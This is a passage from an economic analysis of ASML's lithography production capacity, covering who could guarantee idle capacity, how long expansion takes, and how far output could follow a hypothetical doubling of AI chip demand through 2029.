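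Making those chips would also require other companies' tools. A UBS analyst estimated in June that ASML could sell more than $46 billion of machines in 2027, enough to support a wafer fab equipment market of about $200 billion, 余 reported. That implies about $3.30 of other tools for each dollar of ASML's machines, so 100 extra EUV systems worth $20 billion would need about $67 billion of other tools a year. If idle capacity cost the other toolmakers as much per dollar of sales as it would cost ASML, it would add about $16 billion a year, bringing the total to $21 billion, or 3.7% of AI spending in 2026. This estimate is probably too high, because etching and deposition tools are simpler to build and their makers can move staff between products more easily.

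### Who could give the guarantee

ASML could bear its own share. It ended the third quarter of 2026 with €12.7 billion of cash and short-term investments, even after buybacks (ASML, 2026). An idle year would cost it €1.6 billion. ASML is cautious because the reward for building early goes mainly to its customers. A guarantee would let those customers pay for early capacity, which they value more than ASML does.

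AI developers want the chips most but are the least reliable guarantors, because a developer whose revenue has collapsed cannot pay for empty cleanrooms, just as SolarWorld could not pay for polysilicon. Large cloud companies are safer, since most of them also earn money from advertising, software or retail. But each would prefer the others to pay, because ASML can sell the extra machines to any chipmaker, which can then sell its chips to anyone. A joint guarantee by several cloud companies would solve this, although competition authorities might object to buyers coordinating on how much a monopoly supplier should build.

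Chipmakers already sign contracts with toolmakers and could write the guarantee into them. For TSMC, $4.9 billion would be about 8% of its planned capital spending in 2026. But TSMC would be paying for machines that Samsung or Intel might use, and a chipmaker that profits from a shortage has less reason to end it. Chipmakers would be more willing to offer the guarantee if their customers shared the cost, for instance through the long-term agreements they are already signing.

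A government could pay in a bust without going bankrupt, but it is harder to see which government would agree to. Dutch taxpayers would be insuring ASML, which could easily insure itself, and the benefit would go mostly to American cloud companies and Asian chipmakers. The American government has more to gain from plentiful AI chips, but it also restricts where ASML and other toolmakers can sell, and a new export rule could leave the factory halls it had guaranteed without work. The case for public money was stronger for vaccines, because most of the benefit went to people who could not have paid the manufacturers for faster delivery, whereas cloud companies can pay toolmakers for it.

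Whoever gives the guarantee could make it more credible by paying the money into a separate account before ASML starts to build. ASML could draw on it only for slots that an auditor had confirmed were ready and idle, and the customers would get back the rest. This would remove the risk that the guarantor fails in the same crash. Customers would lose the use of the money for several years, which would cost them about €0.9 billion a year at 5% interest on the full €18.4 billion.

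The guarantee also has to reach suppliers, who bear nearly two thirds of the cost of an idle year in this estimate. Suppliers build what their customers tell them to prepare for. According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Dassen told analysts that ASML started slowly on immersion systems in 2026 because it had told Zeiss in 2025 to prepare for far fewer of them. If ASML's customers guaranteed only its halls, Zeiss would still have to decide whether to make optics for 100 machines that might never be built.

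ASML could pass the protection on to its suppliers, as it already does when it lends Zeiss money for new plant. But a loan leaves Zeiss in debt if orders collapse, so the guarantee would have to cancel the debt or pay Zeiss directly. Covering every supplier would be slow and probably unnecessary, because those that make standard parts can find other buyers. The guarantee could focus on the few whose plants serve only lithography and take years to expand.

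## How fast output could follow a surge that doubles demand each year

A guarantee that covered ASML and its slowest suppliers would remove most of their reason to hesitate, but customers would still have to wait for the machines. The delay between a clear signal of demand and full output has three stages: hesitation, which ends with the decision to expand; preparation, which ends with the first extra machine; and ramp-up to full output. Deposits, guarantees and better forecasts mainly shorten hesitation, because preparation and ramp-up depend more on permits, construction, training and parts.

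### Expanding inside existing halls

Customers began asking ASML for many more machines a few weeks after January 2026. In April the company said it could build at least 80 low-NA EUV systems in 2027, and in July it settled on about 85. ASML therefore took between two and five months to set its 2027 plan, depending on whether the April statement counts as a decision.

Even two months may be too long. In July, Fouquet told analysts that ASML had been working extremely hard for six to nine months to increase output, according to Benzinga. That would put the start between October 2025 and January 2026, before ASML told investors about the surge.

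ASML has taken longer to settle its plans for 2028. In July it was investigating an output of 110 systems, and in October it was still looking for ways to go further. The company will present a revised long-term outlook to investors on 10 June 2027. If it waits until then to commit to a larger expansion, the commitment will come about eight months after it admitted that supply would fall short.

Preparation takes little time when the halls already exist. Between April and July, ASML found room in its 2026 output for a few more low-NA systems. Ramp-up is slower, because ASML needs two more years to raise output from 65 systems to 110. Hesitation accounts for at most five of the 35 months from February 2026 to the end of 2028.

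This calculation starts in 2026. If the shortage of 2021 and 2022 was already a clear signal, the calculation should also include the years when ASML held back part of its expansion, and it would then show much more hesitation.

### The new site in Eindhoven

ASML's second large campus in the Netherlands gives a rough idea of how long a new site takes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | ASML and the city of Eindhoven sign a statement of intent |
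| 2025 | ASML brings forward the first staff's arrival from about 2030 to 2028 |
| March 2026 | The province grants a nitrogen permit |
| Mid-2026 | Preparatory groundwork begins |
| September 2026 | ASML breaks ground |
| Early 2028 | First staff due to arrive |
| 2029 | First phase due for completion |

The statement of intent that ASML and Eindhoven signed on 22 April 2024 was not binding, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML, Eindhoven sign development deal bringing 20,000 jobs* (2024). Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML intends to stick to its home base*, reported that ASML would commit once it felt sure of getting the talent, infrastructure, housing and investment climate it needed. Techzine's *ASML is allowed to expand in Dutch city of Eindhoven* reported that the company also wanted the Dutch parliament to keep favourable tax rules for foreign staff. CNA's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing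 facilities in major expansion* reported that ASML threatened that year to put new manufacturing abroad if officials did not meet its needs.

About a year after the plan became public, ASML was talking of moving the first staff in by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML accelerates 50-football-fields-size mega expansion plans in the Netherlands*. By then it clearly meant to build. So ASML hesitated for at most about 12 of the 28 months between the statement of intent and the start of construction. It spent part of that time bargaining with the government, which doesn't mean it doubted demand from its customers.

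The rest of the time went on plans, permits and land. IO+'s *ASML breaks ground on a 20,000-worker Eindhoven campus* (2026) describes four objections filed with the Dutch Council of State and a provincial nitrogen emissions permit that required ASML to improve nearby woodland. Six of nine landowners accepted the city's offer, and the others faced expropriation. The grid operator TenneT also has to extend a high-voltage station to supply the campus.

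A customer could not have skipped most of these steps by paying more, but governments could have shortened them. The Dutch government has set aside €2.5 billion for housing, infrastructure and power in the region. Similar work done in 2022 might have let ASML start building before the surge.

Construction at ASML's Eindhoven site should take 16 to 40 months from the groundbreaking in September 2026. IO+ expects the first buildings, including a factory with cleanrooms, to be operational by 2028, while ASML (2026) gives 2029 for the whole first phase. Tokyo Electron's new building in Miyagi, begun in 2025 and due in 2027, suggests that about two years is normal for a toolmaker. Preparation at Eindhoven will have taken three to nearly five years from ASML's apparent decision in 2025.

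The first phase may also add less output than its size suggests. It will house at least 3,000 employees, but ASML intends the workplaces mainly for teams moving from its existing sites. Their departure will free space in Veldhoven, though ASML has not said how many more machines this will allow it to build. The campus will use a new production method, adapted from the car and aerospace industries, that ASML calls a flow factory. ASML expects it to speed up the making and installation of modules. New methods usually take time to work well, so ramp-up could easily take another year or two.

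### What ASML can do in one year, two years and longer

Within a year, ASML can get more out of its existing halls, staff and machines. It can shorten assembly so that each bay produces more systems, and run extra shifts where it has enough trained people. It can also sell more upgrades for the machines in customers' factories. ASML expects sales of services and upgrades to grow by more than 30% in 2026. In the second quarter, these sales were about €300 million above its forecast, mainly because customers bought more upgrades.

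ASML can fill its existing buildings in one to two years. The 110 systems it is considering for 2028 would fit, but growth becomes harder after that. If the company laid out its halls for 90 systems a year, it would have to cut the time each machine spends there by 37% to build 143 a year. It may manage this, but it will more probably need some of the new space in Eindhoven.

In three years or more, ASML has time to open new sites and train staff for them. Research takes about as long to produce results. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which exposes wafers faster and should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, 50% more than the 220 ASML specifies for its current model. The next model, the NXE:3800F, should process 260 an hour.

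ASML is relying on the quicker measures until the campus opens. In October, Dassen said more machines, upgrades and faster models would together provide "a significant enhancement to our customers' capacity", according to CNA's *ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

### Demand for 520 machines in 2029

The table compares ASML's plans with a hypothetical surge in which demand for low-NA systems doubles every year from the 65 that ASML expects to ship in 2026. ASML has announced no figure for 2029, so the table assumes another increase of 30%.

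| Year | Demand | ASML's planned output | Planned output in 2026 machines | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 100% |
| 2027 | 130 | 85 | 94 | 72% |
| 2028 | 260 | 110 | 137 | 53% |
| 2029 | 520 | 143 | 198 | 38% |

The fourth column accounts for faster machine models. It uses Dassen's estimate for 2027, that 30% more machines would provide about 45% more wafer capacity, for all three years. If the column counted only machines, it would show ASML meeting 65% of demand in 2027 and 27% in 2029.

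Extending Dassen's estimate to 2029 is optimistic. He said that all the low-NA systems shipped in 2027 would be either the current model, which processes 220 wafers an hour, or the next one, which processes 260. The 2027 average would therefore be at least 220, and if that is 12% faster than the 2026 average, the 2026 average must be at least 197. Even if every machine shipped in 2029 processed 260, the average would be at most 32% higher than in 2026, while the table assumes 39%. That would lower the 2029 figure from 198 to about 188, unless ASML releases another model by then or its machines run for more of the day.

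Upgrading installed machines could close the gap in 2027. About 300 EUV systems were in use in early 2026, and there will be roughly 365 by the end of the year. Making all of them 10% faster would add as much capacity as the 36 missing machines. Because the older machines are slower, the upgrade would have to be somewhat larger than that. In 2028 the gap would be 123 machines, and the whole stock would need to become another 25% faster. By 2029 the gap would be 322 machines, and upgrades would make only a modest difference.

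Other toolmakers would also struggle to keep up. Even Applied Materials' plan to double its quarterly output by 2028 would fall well short of demand that quadrupled in two years.

### How much an earlier decision would have helped

If ASML had made the same decisions earlier, it would have reached each level of output sooner. The next table gives output in equivalents of 2026 machines, assuming the number of machines grows by 30% a year in every case. New models would not arrive any earlier, because their dates depend on ASML's research.

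| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 130 | 260 | 520 |
| ASML's current plan | 94 | 137 | 198 |
| Same plan, five months earlier | 105 | 152 | 221 |
| Same plan, one year earlier | 123 | 178 | 258 |
| Capacity for 90 systems ready in 2026 | 131 | 189 | 274 |

Removing all five months of hesitation in 2026 would have closed only 7% of the gap in 2029. Acting a year earlier would have closed 18%, but ASML would have had to act before most of its customers knew they wanted more machines.

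The last row shows what would have happened if ASML had finished its 2022 expansion on time, with parts and staff as well as halls. It would have met all of the demand in 2027 and 73% in 2028. This is the strongest evidence in the example that caution reduced later output. ASML made that choice in 2023 to 2025, when orders were weak, and no contract signed in 2026 could have reversed it. By 2029 even the finished expansion would have closed only 24% of the gap, because demand that doubles every year soon outgrows any fixed advantage.

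To meet all of the demand in 2029, ASML would have to build about 375 machines that year, which means increasing output by 79% a year from 2026. In 2022, when customers were queuing, it planned a total increase of 80% over three to four years.

### A full guarantee given now

Suppose customers gave ASML a full guarantee at the end of 2026 for 100 extra low-NA systems a year, like the one costed in the previous section, and ASML started work the next day. The number it could deliver by 2029 would depend on how long it took to prepare and how quickly it could then increase production.

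On a cautious estimate, preparation would take three years and ramp-up two. The first extra machines would appear at the start of 2030, with about 25 that year, 75 in 2031 and the full 100 in 2032. The guarantee would make no difference in 2029, when customers would still be 322 machines short despite having paid for it.

On an optimistic estimate, ASML would ship its first extra machine after 18 months and reach full output a year later. This would require suppliers to expand at the same speed and ASML to start with land and permits in hand, as it now has for at least part of the Eindhoven campus. ASML would ship about 12 extra machines in 2028 and 88 in 2029. Measured in 2026-equivalent machines, its 2029 output would be 320 instead of 198, enough to meet 62% of demand.

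A guarantee could add anywhere from zero to 122 machines in 2029, depending almost entirely on how fast ASML and its suppliers can build facilities and train staff. Nobody outside the company can narrow that range much. The optimistic estimate assumes that ASML could open a working hall about as soon as it now expects the first staff to arrive in Eindhoven. The cautious estimate assumes the hall would open on ASML's official date for completing the first phase there.

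Customers could ask for a bigger guarantee. At the optimistic pace, ASML would need about 265 extra slots instead of 100 to meet all of the demand in 2029. If every 100 machines require 10,000 people, as the earlier estimate assumed, it would have to hire about 26,500, more than half its present workforce. If it hired close to 10,000 a year, as it did in the pandemic boom, it would still be recruiting in the summer of 2029, and the newest recruits would not yet be trained. The 18 months and the year of ramp-up are therefore plausible for 100 extra machines but not for 265.

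Customers would still get something for their money in the cautious case. If the doubling continued, demand would reach 1,040 machines in 2030, and a toolmaker that waited until 2028 to begin would have no extra output until about 2031. A guarantee also lets ASML start several slow steps at once, such as ordering optics, training engineers and applying for permits for later phases. The campus could eventually hold up to 20,000 workplaces, nearly seven times the number in its first phase.

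The guarantee cannot help in 2027, when the only quick remedies are shorter assembly times and upgrades. Because new production lines are slow to start, the extra machines from 2029 would mostly add to chip supply in 2030 and later.

### Money against building time

Elon Musk is the best-known person to argue that toolmakers and chipmakers could move much faster if they wanted to. He has complained about chipmakers' pace, and his Terafab team reportedly offered a premium for priority, which suggests he thinks the companies are held back mostly by unwillingness that enough money or certainty would overcome.

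Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts more weight on physical limits, first in chipmakers' cleanrooms and later in toolmakers' own capacity. ASML already plans higher EUV output for 2028 than the summary of his March interview projected for 2030, probably partly because customers have signaled stronger demand since then.

ASML's investors tend to agree with Patel that supply will stay short. Mark Sloan of Stonehage Fleming told Khaleej Times that "supply rather than demand is likely to remain ASML's key constraint". His fund owns ASML shares, which gain from a long shortage if customers keep paying. He was also predicting that demand would hold up, which is not evidence that building time keeps supply short.

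ASML's revisions in 2026 are partial evidence of how fast output can follow demand. Customers' forecasts and orders both grew between April and October, yet ASML raised its plan for 2027 by only about five systems. For 2028, it went from giving no figure to giving one of 110 systems, and perhaps 122. Firmer demand had little effect on planned output one year ahead and more on output two years ahead, though ASML has not yet committed to the larger numbers. Similarly, a purchase guarantee did not make Pfizer's raw-material suppliers expand fast enough in 2020.

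Both views could therefore be right about different years. Until about 2028, building time limits output, and even a rich and determined buyer can mostly just move up the queue. From 2029 or 2030, output depends more on what ASML, its suppliers and their customers decide in 2026 and 2027. Musk's target of late 2028 for volume production at Terafab falls in the first period, so he would probably have to get machines that would otherwise go to other chipmakers.

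These projections also depend on how fast demand grows, which is harder to forecast than construction. Janardan Menon, the Jefferies analyst, said that trouble financing AI investment and limits on data centres, such as a lack of electric power, could hurt ASML. If these problems held demand growth to 45% a year, ASML's output of wafer capacity would grow just as fast under the assumptions above, and the shortage would not widen.
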